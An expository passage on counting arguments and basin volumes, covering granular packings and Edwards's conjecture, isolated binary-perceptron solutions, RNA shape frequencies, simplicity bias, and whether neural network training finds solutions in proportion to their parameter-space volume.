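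These tests check the theory's consequences and could succeed even if the conjecture were false. Ω(*V*) appears in both distributions of a pair, so it cancels in their ratio. Even if some packings were a million times more likely than others of the same volume, the line would still be straight as long as these weights stayed the same at both compactivities. Testing the conjecture itself requires finding the probabilities of individual packings.

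With few enough grains, researchers can measure how often each packing forms by repeating the process many times. Gao, Blawzdziewicz and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental Demonstration of Nonuniform Frequency Distributions of Granular Packings*, placed seven plastic disks of two sizes between glass plates. They shook the disks to randomise their positions, let them settle, and then used a faster, gentler vibration to relax the friction. They did this 180,000 times and also simulated disks falling under gravity. The simulation needed about a billion trials to find about 728 stable packings, because some were so rare. The packings' probabilities varied by many orders of magnitude. Packings that were common in the experiment tended to be common in the simulation too, even though the disks moved quite differently.

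### Measuring a basin without finding them all

The number of packings grows exponentially with the number of grains, so repetition soon becomes impractical. *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids* (Xu, Frenkel and Liu, 2011) introduced a way to measure the volume of one basin at a time.

To measure a basin's volume, researchers first find a packing by minimising the energy of a random arrangement. They then let a point wander at random inside that packing's basin, tied to the minimum by an imaginary spring. After each proposed move, they minimise the energy again and reject the move if it leads to a different packing. When the spring is stiff, the point stays so close to the minimum that the basin's edge hardly matters, and a formula gives the volume available to it. They then loosen the spring in steps and record the point's average squared distance from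 the minimum at each one. Adding up these averages from the stiffest spring to no spring, and combining the total with the stiff-spring volume, gives the logarithm of the basin's volume.

The method was checked on systems of 8 to 16 disks, where each volume could also be estimated from how often random starts led to the packing. The two estimates agreed.

The measured volumes also give the total number of packings. Random starts land in large basins more often than small ones, so the average volume of the sampled basins is too high. Weighting each sampled basin by 1/*v*, where *v* is its volume, corrects this. In the row of ten states, the two basins contain 7 and 3 states. A random start lands in them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the average of 1/*v* is 0.7/7 + 0.3/3 = 0.2. Multiplying by the ten states gives 2, the number of basins. For Xu and colleagues' disks, the number of packings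 grew by a factor of about 2.3 with each extra disk.

If many packings have basins so small that random starts never find them, the corrected estimate misses them. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a formula for the whole distribution of basin volumes, and found that the logarithms of the volumes roughly followed a bell curve. *Numerical calculation of granular entropy* (2013) later applied basin volumes to larger systems.

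### Equality at the jamming threshold

Stefano Martiniani and colleagues used basin volumes to test Edwards's conjecture in *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture*. They compared two kinds of entropy for packings of 64 disks. If there are Ω packings and packing *i* has probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, these are

*S*<sub>B</sub> = ln Ω and *S*<sub>G</sub> = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

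*S*<sub>G</sub> is lower than *S*<sub>B</sub> unless all the probabilities are equal. In the row of ten states, the two resting places have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so *S*<sub>B</sub> is ln 2, or 0.69, and *S*<sub>G</sub> is 0.61.

At high densities the two entropies of the packings differed, and packings under lower pressure tended to have larger basins. The entropies converged as the density fell and became equal when the disks covered about 82% of the area. The link between pressure and basin size also weakened, and extrapolation suggested that it would disappear at the same density. Martiniani and colleagues then used the variation in pressure, which they could measure in systems of up to 128 disks, to estimate that packings in very large systems become equally probable at 84.1% coverage. This matched their estimates of 84.1% and 84.4% for the point where packings stop being jammed.

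Real grains such as sand barely compress, so they are usually very near that point. Edwards's conjecture may therefore hold under the conditions it was meant for, even though it fails when the grains press hard against each other. Gao and colleagues found unequal frequencies for seven disks in a narrow cell under gravity, but this does not contradict the conjecture, because the predicted equality is for large systems.

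The result depends on how researchers minimise the energy. Martiniani and colleagues used FIRE, a fast method that gives the particles some inertia, so the system can coast over a low ridge into a basin that pure descent would not have reached. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, compared FIRE with a much more accurate method of steepest descent. For systems of more than about 64 particles, FIRE almost never reached the packing that steepest descent leads to. It also made the large basins they measured seem larger than they were. They conclude that this calls into question the scope of earlier findings about basin geometry, including those in the test of Edwards's conjecture.

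The test still applies to packings made with FIRE, since Martiniani and colleagues used FIRE both to make the packings and to measure the basins. It doesn't establish whether the basins of pure descent also become equal at the jamming threshold.

Even pure descent is hard to simulate. Bautista and Corwin (2025), in *Numerically Discovered Inherent States are Always Protocol Dependent in Jammed Packings*, ran steepest descent from the same starting points with different step sizes. The path often approaches a saddle, a pass between two valleys, where a slightly longer step can carry it into the other valley. Avoiding this required steps that shrank so quickly as the number of particles grew that they consider it practically impossible to find the right minimum for 64 particles or more. Suryadevara and colleagues disagree, and report that their method works for up to about 1,000 particles.

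A basin therefore depends on both the landscape and the optimizer. But a forecast may need only the overall distribution of outcomes, which can be less sensitive to the optimizer than where each starting point ends up. Hagh and colleagues found that FIRE and steepest descent often led to different packings from the same start, yet gave basin-volume distributions that agreed to within counting error. Suryadevara and colleagues, however, found that FIRE biased the distribution of outcomes toward packings with somewhat lower energy.

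Hagh and colleagues' results for 67 spheres also show that a low-energy packing can have a small basin. Of two billion descents from random starts, only one reached the packing with the third-lowest energy they found. A Langevin process that had settled at a low enough temperature, however, would visit this packing far more often than most others.

Repeated disturbances favoured large basins. When Hagh and colleagues repeatedly pushed a packing just out of its basin and let it settle in a neighbouring one, the chance that it had not reached any of the ten largest basins fell tenfold about every seven pushes. This rate hardly depended on the size of the starting basin. The neighbours of a small basin are on average no smaller than those of a large one, so even a very unusual packing is only a few pushes away from common ones.

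### Rare solutions that algorithms find

Rare packings are hard to find because their basins are small. In the *binary perceptron*, a simple model of learning, nearly all solutions are hard to find, and algorithms reach an exponentially small minority.

The binary perceptron is an artificial neuron with *n* weights, each either +1 or −1, that must satisfy *m* = α*n* constraints. Each constraint multiplies every weight by its own random number and requires the products to add up to at least κ√*n*, for some fixed κ. A solution is a choice of weights that satisfies every constraint. For κ = 0, a random choice satisfies each constraint half the time, so there are on average 2<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> solutions. With 1,000 weights and 300 constraints, that is about 5 × 10<sup>210</sup>.

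Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that almost all solutions are isolated, meaning that one has to flip more than some fixed fraction of the weights at once to reach any other solution. This is because about √*n* of the constraints only just hold in any solution. Flipping one weight changes every sum a little, which gives each of these constraints a fair chance of failing. With 10,000 weights, about 100 constraints would be this close to failing. If each still held after a flip with probability 0.8, all 100 would hold with probability 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Flipping more weights changes the sums more, which makes it less likely that all the constraints still hold. Up to a certain distance, this outweighs the growing number of combinations to try.

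Simple algorithms often solve the problem in practice, although typical solutions are isolated and should be hard to find even with few constraints. Choices of weights near an isolated solution are not solutions, so they give an algorithm little guidance. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015), by Carlo Baldassi and colleagues, offered an explanation based on methods from statistical physics. Some solutions lie close together in rare regions that simple learning rules can reach. These solutions withstand small changes to the weights and generalise better to new examples than typical solutions do.

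Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved part of this picture in *Binary perceptron*. If there are few enough constraints per weight, a connected cluster of solutions stretches almost all the way across the space, and one can walk through it by flipping one weight at a time. They also gave an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in time proportional to *n*². It sets a first block of weights arbitrarily. For each later block, it picks out the constraints that most need correcting and sets every weight in the block by a majority vote among them.

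This left open whether algorithms could also find isolated solutions. Gong, Brice Huang, Li and Mark Sellke proved in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) that an algorithm whose output changes only slightly when its input does cannot find them with probability above about 0.84. Li and Schoenbach proved a much stronger limit for *online* algorithms in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026). These algorithms read the numbers that multiply one weight, fix that weight permanently, then move on to the next. The probability that such an algorithm ends at an isolated solution shrinks to zero as *n* grows, even with unlimited computing time.

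Li and Schoenbach's proof starts from the last few weights. Two solutions that differ only in those weights would be close together, so neither would be isolated. The weights already fixed can therefore lead to at most one isolated solution. To reach it, the algorithm has to set every remaining weight correctly without having seen the numbers still to come, and Li and Schoenbach show that it almost never can.

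A solution drawn uniformly at random would almost certainly be isolated. A noisy process that had settled at a low temperature would almost certainly reach an isolated solution too, because all solutions satisfy every constraint and are therefore equally likely. Low loss rules out nearly all choices of weights but does not distinguish isolated solutions from clustered ones. The algorithms reach clustered solutions because of how they search, the opposite of what a count of the solutions would predict.

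The way algorithms search also limits how many problems they can solve. For κ = 0, solutions exist up to an α of about 0.833, but Li and Schoenbach report that online algorithms stop working between 0.327 and 0.367. These theorems cover particular kinds of algorithm. Trying every choice of weights would also find isolated solutions, but the time doubles with each extra weight.

### When counting works despite selection

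One kind of count predicts the shapes of evolved RNA molecules very well, even though natural selection also optimizes.

RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself as certain units pair up, and the pattern of pairs is its shape, or *secondary structure*. Many sequences fold into the same shape. Biologists call the sequence the *genotype*, the shape the *phenotype*, and the rule that assigns a shape to each sequence a *genotype–phenotype map*.

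The map from sequences to shapes is very uneven. In *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014), the frequency *F* of a shape is the share of all sequences that fold into it, and a small minority of shapes accounts for the majority of sequences. This is partly because two positions can pair in only 6 of their 16 possible combinations, so each pair in a shape rules out 5/8 of the sequences. A shape with three pairs is compatible with about 5% of sequences, and one with eight pairs with about 0.04%. Only some of the compatible sequences fold into the shape, since many have a more stable alternative.

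In 2015 Kamaludin Dingle, Schaper and Louis computed the shapes of natural non-coding RNA, which cells use directly instead of translating it into protein, and of random sequences of the same lengths. The longest had 126 units, a length at which about 7 × 10<sup>75</sup> sequences are possible. They compared properties such as the number of stems (runs of consecutive pairs) and how often a mutation leaves the shape unchanged. The distributions were very similar, although the random sample took no account of natural selection.

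In a 2022 follow-up, Dingle, Louis, Fatme Ghaddar and Petr Šulc grouped shapes into broader classes so they could compare frequencies directly. The classes that random sequences produced most often were also the most common in a large database of natural RNA. Most possible classes did not appear in nature.

This success depends on counting sequences rather than shapes. Dingle and colleagues gave every sequence equal weight, which weights each shape by the number of sequences that produce it. That number plays the same role as the volume of a basin. Giving every shape equal weight would lead to the badly wrong prediction that natural RNA has mostly rare shapes.

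Schaper and Louis explain that the frequencies can matter even under selection, because mutation has to produce a shape before selection can favour it. To a first approximation, the chance that a mutation produces a given shape is proportional to *F*. Suppose a population produces 1,000 new mutants in each generation. A useful shape with *F* = 10<sup>−3</sup> appears about once a generation, while a better one with *F* = 10<sup>−10</sup> appears about once in ten million generations. The common shape can spread through the whole population long before the better one appears. In their simulations, frequent shapes took over even when mutation could have produced much fitter but rarer ones.

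The close match between natural and random RNA does not show that selection has no effect. Selection may act on details of the sequence that the shape does not capture, and it may not favor a rare shape if common ones work well enough. The comparison also uses computed shapes for both groups, so errors in the folding model could affect both alike. The method does not work for proteins, since most random chains of amino acids do not fold reliably.

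### The simplicity-bias bound

The common RNA shapes also tend to be simple. In 2018 Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis proposed that many other maps from inputs to outputs favour simple outputs in the same way. If we choose an input at random, the probability *P*(*x*) of getting output *x* satisfies

*P*(*x*) ≤ 2<sup>−*aK*(*x*)−*b*</sup>.

Here *K*(*x*) is the *complexity* of *x*. Ideally this would be its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints *x*. No program can calculate that length for every *x*, so researchers estimate it from how well *x* compresses. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *x*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits has a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and one of 40 bits at most about one in 10<sup>12</sup>.

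The bound follows from a way of describing outputs. Anyone who knows the map can work out the probability of every output and give short labels to the likely ones. An output with probability *P*(*x*) can have a label of about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*x*)) bits. The label and a description of the map together identify *x*, so the shortest description of *x* can't be much longer than the two combined. If describing the map takes *c* bits, then

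*K*(*x*) ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*x*)) + *c*, and therefore *P*(*x*) ≤ 2<sup>−*K*(*x*)+*c*</sup>.

A likely output must therefore be simple, as long as the map is simple too.

A small map from 17 input bits to 16 output bits shows the effect. If the first input bit is 0, the map repeats the second bit 16 times and ignores the rest. If the first bit is 1, it copies the other 16 bits. A string of 16 zeros has a probability just over 1/4, since a quarter of all inputs begin with 00. An irregular string comes from only one input, so its probability is 1 in 131,072.

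The alternating string 0101010101010101 is also simple, but it too comes from only one input. The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be unlikely. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that maps with simplicity bias typically have many simple but improbable outputs.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) explains why outputs far below the bound have little total probability. They come from unusually simple inputs, as the alternating string does, and most inputs are not simple. Fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. This counting argument is sound because the inputs are drawn uniformly at random.

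Not every map has simplicity bias. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) lists conditions that favour it, namely many more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and a map with a short description. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) also requires the map to be nonlinear.

A version of the logistic map shows how the bias can arise. Suppose we choose a number *r* between 0 and 4 at random, repeatedly replace *x* with *rx*(1 − *x*), and after many steps begin recording whether *x* is above or below one half. *x* settles at a value below one half if *r* is less than 2, and above one half if *r* is between 2 and 3. The two constant patterns therefore have a combined probability of at least three-quarters, and the rest is spread over a huge number of other patterns.

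If we instead double *x* at each step, dropping the whole-number part, and again record whether it is above or below one half, the record is the starting number written in binary. If the starting number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every pattern of a given length is equally likely, so this map has no simplicity bias, even though it is just as short to describe.

The bound also assumes that inputs are random, as mutations roughly are. To design an RNA molecule with a particular shape, biochemists use programs that start from some sequence and keep the changes that bring its predicted shape closer to the target. These programs can find sequences for shapes so rare that no feasible random sample would contain them.

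## Counting functions and counting parameters in neural networks

Training a neural network is also a guided search, and the most obvious way to count its possible results gives a badly wrong forecast. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) describe a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 10,000<sup>2</sup>, or 100 million, possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>, functions that assign an answer to every problem. The training data consisted of 992 problems. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions get all of those right, and only one of them is addition.

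If training were equally likely to produce any function that fits the data, the network would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of these functions get more than half of the new problems right, but the number was too small for their software. We can estimate it by hand. With *N* new problems, there are about 2<sup>*N*</sup> ways to choose half of them, and a random function gets every problem in a given half right with probability 1/19,999<sup>*N*/2</sup>. Multiplying these two numbers gives an estimate of about one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>.

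Trained networks nevertheless *generalise*, meaning they also give correct answers to problems outside the training data. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, as long as programmers adjust the initial parameters and the size of the training steps to the width. The count implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions.

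### Bad solutions exist

Networks may generalise partly because they cannot represent most of the bad functions. Specifying one of the functions in the addition example takes about 179 megabytes, so a network with fewer than about 45 million 32-bit parameters has fewer possible settings than there are functions. But even small networks can represent many bad functions, and training can find them if researchers change what it rewards.

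Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, did this by "poisoning" the loss. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of an image, the usual loss is the average of −ln *p* over the training images. Huang and colleagues added a second set of images, on which they rewarded wrong answers, and minimised

(1 − β) × (average of −ln *p* over the training images) + β × (average of −ln(1 − *p*) over the poison images),

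where β sets the strength of the poison. They trained two networks to read photographs of house numbers, with the same architecture and initial parameters. Both got every training image right. On new images, the ordinary network was right 97.1% of the time and the poisoned one 28.2%.

In a simpler task with two classes of points, they started the poisoned training from various stages of an ordinary training run. Near every stage they found parameters that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new points. The ordinary run had therefore passed close to many bad solutions, yet it ended with 98.5% accuracy on new points.

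A model with many parameters can fit its training data perfectly and still do poorly on new data. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 to classify the same 50,000 images. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the network got 92% of new images right and the linear model 49%. The two models have similar numbers of parameters but turn them into functions in different ways.

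Huang and colleagues proposed that training finds good solutions because they take up more room than bad ones. Around each solution, they measured the region in which the loss stays below 0.1. For the house numbers, the regions around good solutions had at least 10<sup>10,000</sup> times the volume of those around bad ones. A small difference in width can produce a ratio this large. In a space of 270,000 dimensions, a region that is 9% wider in every direction has about 10<sup>10,000</sup> times the volume. But these regions are not basins of attraction, which also include starting points with a much higher loss.

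### From parameters to functions

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings, so counting each function once gives the wrong weights. The *parameter–function map* assigns a function to each setting of a network's parameters. It resembles the map from RNA sequences to shapes, where a few shapes account for most sequences.

A single artificial neuron shows the difference between the two counts. It has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b* is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If each of *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them make the neuron output 0 for every input, and four make it always output 1. The other eleven each give a different function.

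Suppose the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have output 0 in the training data. Four Boolean functions fit the data, one for each way of assigning outputs to the two remaining inputs.

| Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, 1) | Settings that give this function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When we count functions, each of the four has a probability of 1/4, but when we count settings, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 12/15, or 80%. If that function is the right one, a random setting that fits the training data gets the new inputs right 87% of the time on average. If the neuron should have learned to output *x*<sub>2</sub> instead, such a setting gets them right only 13% of the time. Counting functions would give 50% in both cases. An uneven map from settings to functions therefore helps only when disproportionately many settings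 produce the right function.

In a real network the parameters vary continuously, so we measure a volume instead of counting settings. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that random parameters, drawn from the distribution that programmers use to start training, give the function *f*. If we keep only the draws that fit the training data *S*, a function that fits has probability

*P*(*f* | *S*) = *P*(*f*)/*P*(*S*),

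where *P*(*S*) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Among these functions, *P*(*f*) alone decides which are likely. The simplicity-bias bound implies that only simple functions can have a large *P*(*f*), so this should favour good solutions wherever the patterns in the data are simple.

According to the *volume hypothesis*, training finds networks that generalise because they fill most of the region of parameter space that fits the data. This requires a typical fitting network to generalise and training to end up roughly where a random draw would. Neither condition implies the other, since training could favour networks that are unusually good or unusually bad at generalising.

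### Comparing a million training runs with random draws

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020) tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds each function about as often as random sampling does. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, so there were 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, functions it could have learned. They trained the network a million times from random starts, stopping each run as soon as it fitted the training data.

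They drew a million sets of answers from a *Gaussian process*, which describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks and has a formula for taking the training data into account. They used this instead of drawing random networks until one fitted 10,000 images, because that would have taken far too long.

More than half of the 2<sup>100</sup> functions get between 47 and 53 test images wrong, and about one in 10<sup>25</sup> gets three or fewer wrong. But the trained networks got 1.88% wrong on average, and the random draws 1.61%. Both methods produced 913 of the same functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of both, and the two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews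 and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

They attribute the agreement to the enormous range of volumes. If one function has many orders of magnitude more volume than another, more starting points will probably lead to it, even if the details of the search change the numbers somewhat. The agreement should then weaken when the volumes differ less. To test this, they randomised 20% of the training labels, which makes the data less simple. The trained networks misclassified 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.8% for the random draws. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs.

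Even when the agreement is good, the training method affects the error. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, using 512 images per step instead of 32 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. This difference is small compared with the 50% error of a typical function, but large for anyone who wants an accurate network. Mingard and colleagues regard it as a secondary effect because they mainly want to explain why networks generalise at all.

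### Guess and Check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) sampled actual networks instead of relying on a formula for infinitely wide ones. Their *Guess and Check* procedure picks all the parameters at random, keeps the network if it gets every training example right, and otherwise starts again. The number of tries needed grows quickly with the number of examples. Random labels for two classes are all correct about once in 65,536 tries with 16 examples, and about once in four billion with 32. With few training examples, they found that methods that don't use gradients reached about the same accuracy on new examples as SGD. They concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

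The number of guesses helps explain why guessing generalises. Suppose that random parameters give the right function with probability *p*. Guess and Check stops when it reaches that function, or earlier if it finds another function that fits, so it makes at most 1/*p* guesses on average. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that it therefore behaves like a choice among about 1/*p* hypotheses, however many functions the network can represent.

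This tells us how many training examples are enough. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs gets *m* random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. Such a function has about 1/*p* chances to slip through, so Guess and Check ends with one with probability at most e<sup>−ε*m*</sup>/*p*. To keep this below δ, we need

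*m* ≥ [ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/δ)]/ε.

For example, if the right function fills a millionth of parameter space, about 370 examples are enough to be 99% sure of an error below 5%. With the 992 addition problems as examples, the same guarantee would hold if addition filled at least about one part in 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>. If every function had equal probability, *p* would be 10<sup>−430,100,828</sup>, and the formula would require 20 billion examples, 200 times the number of possible addition problems.

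### Whether SGD does better than guessing

The formula applies to guessing, not to SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that SGD does considerably better. They trace Chiang and colleagues' result to starting SGD with every parameter drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Parameters this large produce large outputs. If *m* is now the output for the right class minus the output for the wrong one, the loss on an example is ln(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>). Once *m* reaches 10, both the loss and its slope are about 0.00005, so SGD barely changes the parameters, even if a slight change to the image would change the network's answer.

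Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison, training 2,000 networks with each method to tell 0 from 7 using the same 16 images. With Chiang and colleagues' starting parameters, SGD got 83.6% of new images right and Guess and Check got 82.8%. With the smaller starting parameters that programmers normally use, SGD got 96.3% right. The change made no difference to Guess and Check, because multiplying all the parameters of a layer in these networks by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number and leaves the answers unchanged.

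They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training almost always improved their accuracy on new images. The networks that SGD finds must therefore be a small minority of those that fit. Still, guessing labels would give 50% accuracy, so the parameter–function map accounts for the rise from 50% to 83%, and SGD for the rise from 83% to 96%.

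Varying width and depth is another way to separate the two effects. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the network improved SGD but hardly changed Guess and Check. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse and either made SGD worse or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images and do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves a different pattern for *matrix factorisation*, a simple model that recovers a table of numbers from incomplete information by writing it as a product of matrices. Guess and Check gets worse as the matrices get wider, eventually becoming provably inferior to gradient descent, but it gets better as the number of matrices grows.

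A small case suggests why. Suppose each entry of the table is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*b*<sub>*j*</sub>. If the top row of a two-by-two table is 2, 6 and the lower left entry is 5, the lower right one must be 15. In a wider model, each entry is a sum of many such products with different numbers. If we draw those numbers at random, the entries become almost independent as the sum grows, and knowing the others barely helps predict the missing one. By contrast, when we multiply many random matrices, a single direction comes to dominate the product and the table again looks like *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*b*<sub>*j*</sub>, which helps predict the missing entry if the true table has this form.

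Whether a typical solution generalises therefore depends on the architecture and the task. The theorems also rule out a general version of the volume hypothesis in which gradient descent never matters.

### Estimating volumes in larger networks

Guessing parameters at random will not produce a working language model in practice, so Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose used a different method in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). They estimated the volume of the region around a trained network's parameters where its predictions change by no more than a small fixed amount. To do this, they measured how far they could move from the parameters in random directions before leaving this region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that random initial parameters would land in the region with a probability of about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>.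 That is nearly 12 decimal digits for each of its 31 million parameters.

A probability this small is not evidence against the volume hypothesis. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is also extremely unlikely, but some order has to occur. The hypothesis compares the total volume of networks that generalise with the total volume of those that do not.

The estimate is also probably too low. Suppose a region extends 1 unit in half of its dimensions and 10 units in the other half. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of these lengths, 3.16. But a line in a random direction runs partly along every dimension, so the short dimensions limit it to about 1.41 units before it leaves the region. In a million dimensions, a volume based on such lines is too small by a factor of about 10<sup>350,000</sup>. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by more often choosing directions in which the loss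 is flat, but they don't know how close they get to the true volume.

They also compared an ordinary image classifier of 3.4 million parameters with one trained on a poisoned loss, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training but the smaller one at the end. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time that its losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poison images diverged strongly. This supports the idea that networks that fit the data but generalise badly have smaller volumes.

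Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not draw networks exactly in proportion to their volume and fit. They find a weaker version more realistic, in which training chooses between separate low-loss regions in proportion to their volume but not between the points within a region. Their measurements do not show how often training reaches each region. They suggest measuring the basin of attraction of a given behaviour to find this out.

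### Better solutions that training misses

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) examines unusually good solutions, obtained by training on more data, whereas poisoned networks are unusually bad ones. A network trained on 60 MNIST images classified 67.5% of new images correctly, while one trained on all 60,000 classified 97.7% correctly. The better network also fits the 60 images, so training on those images alone could in principle have found it.

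Fan and colleagues measured the size of the low-loss region for both kinds of network, using only the loss on the small dataset. The region was much smaller for the network trained on more data. Researchers call a solution with a small region *sharp*, because small changes to its parameters raise the loss, and one with a large region *flat*. Flat solutions often generalise better than sharp ones, but here the best solutions were sharp. Their small volume would explain why training on 60 images misses them.

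Adding data changes which solutions have the largest low-loss regions around them. Parameter changes that did not matter for 60 images may cause errors on 6,000, so nearly every region shrinks. The regions around poor solutions shrink fastest or disappear, leaving those around better solutions as the largest. For the solutions that training found on MNIST, the greatest distance to the edge of the region fell by about a third with each tenfold increase in data.

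The pattern held for several collections of images but not for every task. In tasks with points on a spiral and arithmetic with remainders, training on larger datasets sometimes found solutions with smaller regions than other solutions that also fitted. This could still be consistent with the volume hypothesis if there are many solutions with small regions. For example, a million regions, each with a thousandth of the volume of a large one, together have a thousand times its volume. But Fan and colleagues measured regions individually and did not count how many there were.

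In the arithmetic task, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500 hardly changed the training loss, but it greatly improved accuracy on new problems and reduced the volume. The network had moved from a large region of poor solutions to a small region of good ones. Volume may therefore help predict what training finds early, but more training still changes the outcome.

### What happens with more data

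Peleg and Hein found that typical solutions did much worse than those SGD found. Pakman and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2026) with the opposite result. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how many parameter settings have each combination of training loss and performance on new data. In many of their models, typical settings with low training loss did as well as or better than carefully trained networks, although in one case this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

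Yang and colleagues used much larger datasets than Peleg and Hein, so Pakman and colleagues tested whether the amount of data could explain the disagreement, using 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. Random labels for 600 images are all correct with probability 10<sup>−600</sup>, which makes Guess and Check impractical. They instead used the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy.

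Every weight in their networks is +1 or −1, so the smallest network, with 75,958 weights, has 2<sup>75,958</sup> settings. The algorithm wanders among them by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate *g* of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts a proposed move with probability

min(1, *g*(current combination)/*g*(proposed combination)).

This favours combinations that seem rare. After each step, the algorithm raises *g* for its current combination, which makes a return less likely. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller adjustments to *g*. The visits stay equal only if *g* is proportional to the true number of settings, so that the preference for rare combinations exactly cancels their rarity. The longest runs took more than three weeks.

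Pakman and colleagues then looked only at settings that get every training image right, and found the test accuracy most of them have. The table compares this with the average accuracy of networks trained by a version of SGD for binary weights. Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing pictures.

| Images and network | 30 images: typical / SGD | 300 images: typical / SGD | 600 images: typical / SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
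| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 55.9% | 66.6% / 78.3% | 75.0% / 81.7% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 46.2% | 70.5% / 77.0% | 72.9% / 80.0% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 58.0% | 68.7% / 83.6% | 77.1% / 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 56.3% | 62.1% / 69.4% | 67.3% / 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 49.9% | 61.5% / 67.6% | 65.6% / 72.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 76.9% | 68.1% / 79.8% |

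From 30 to 300 images, SGD's advantage shrank in all six cases, by 10 to 17 points. From 300 to 600, it shrank in three cases and grew by about a point or less in the other three. SGD's accuracy often varied by several points between runs, so these small increases may be noise. When Pakman and colleagues used all the training images at every step instead of small batches, the gap grew in only one of the six cases.

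The trend also looks weaker if we compare errors instead of accuracy. For the wider network on MNIST, the accuracy gap fell from 27 points to 10, but the typical setting made 1.65 times as many errors as SGD with 30 images and 1.80 times as many with 600. The gap narrowed partly because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy.

Even so, more data brings typical solutions closer to the accuracy of trained networks. As the dataset grew, the parameter settings that fitted it also became more alike in their test accuracy. Mingard and colleagues had similarly found, with larger datasets, that SGD and random sampling agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. The amount of data thus explains much of why Peleg and Hein disagree with Yang and colleagues, though 600 images are too few to show whether the accuracy gap eventually closes.

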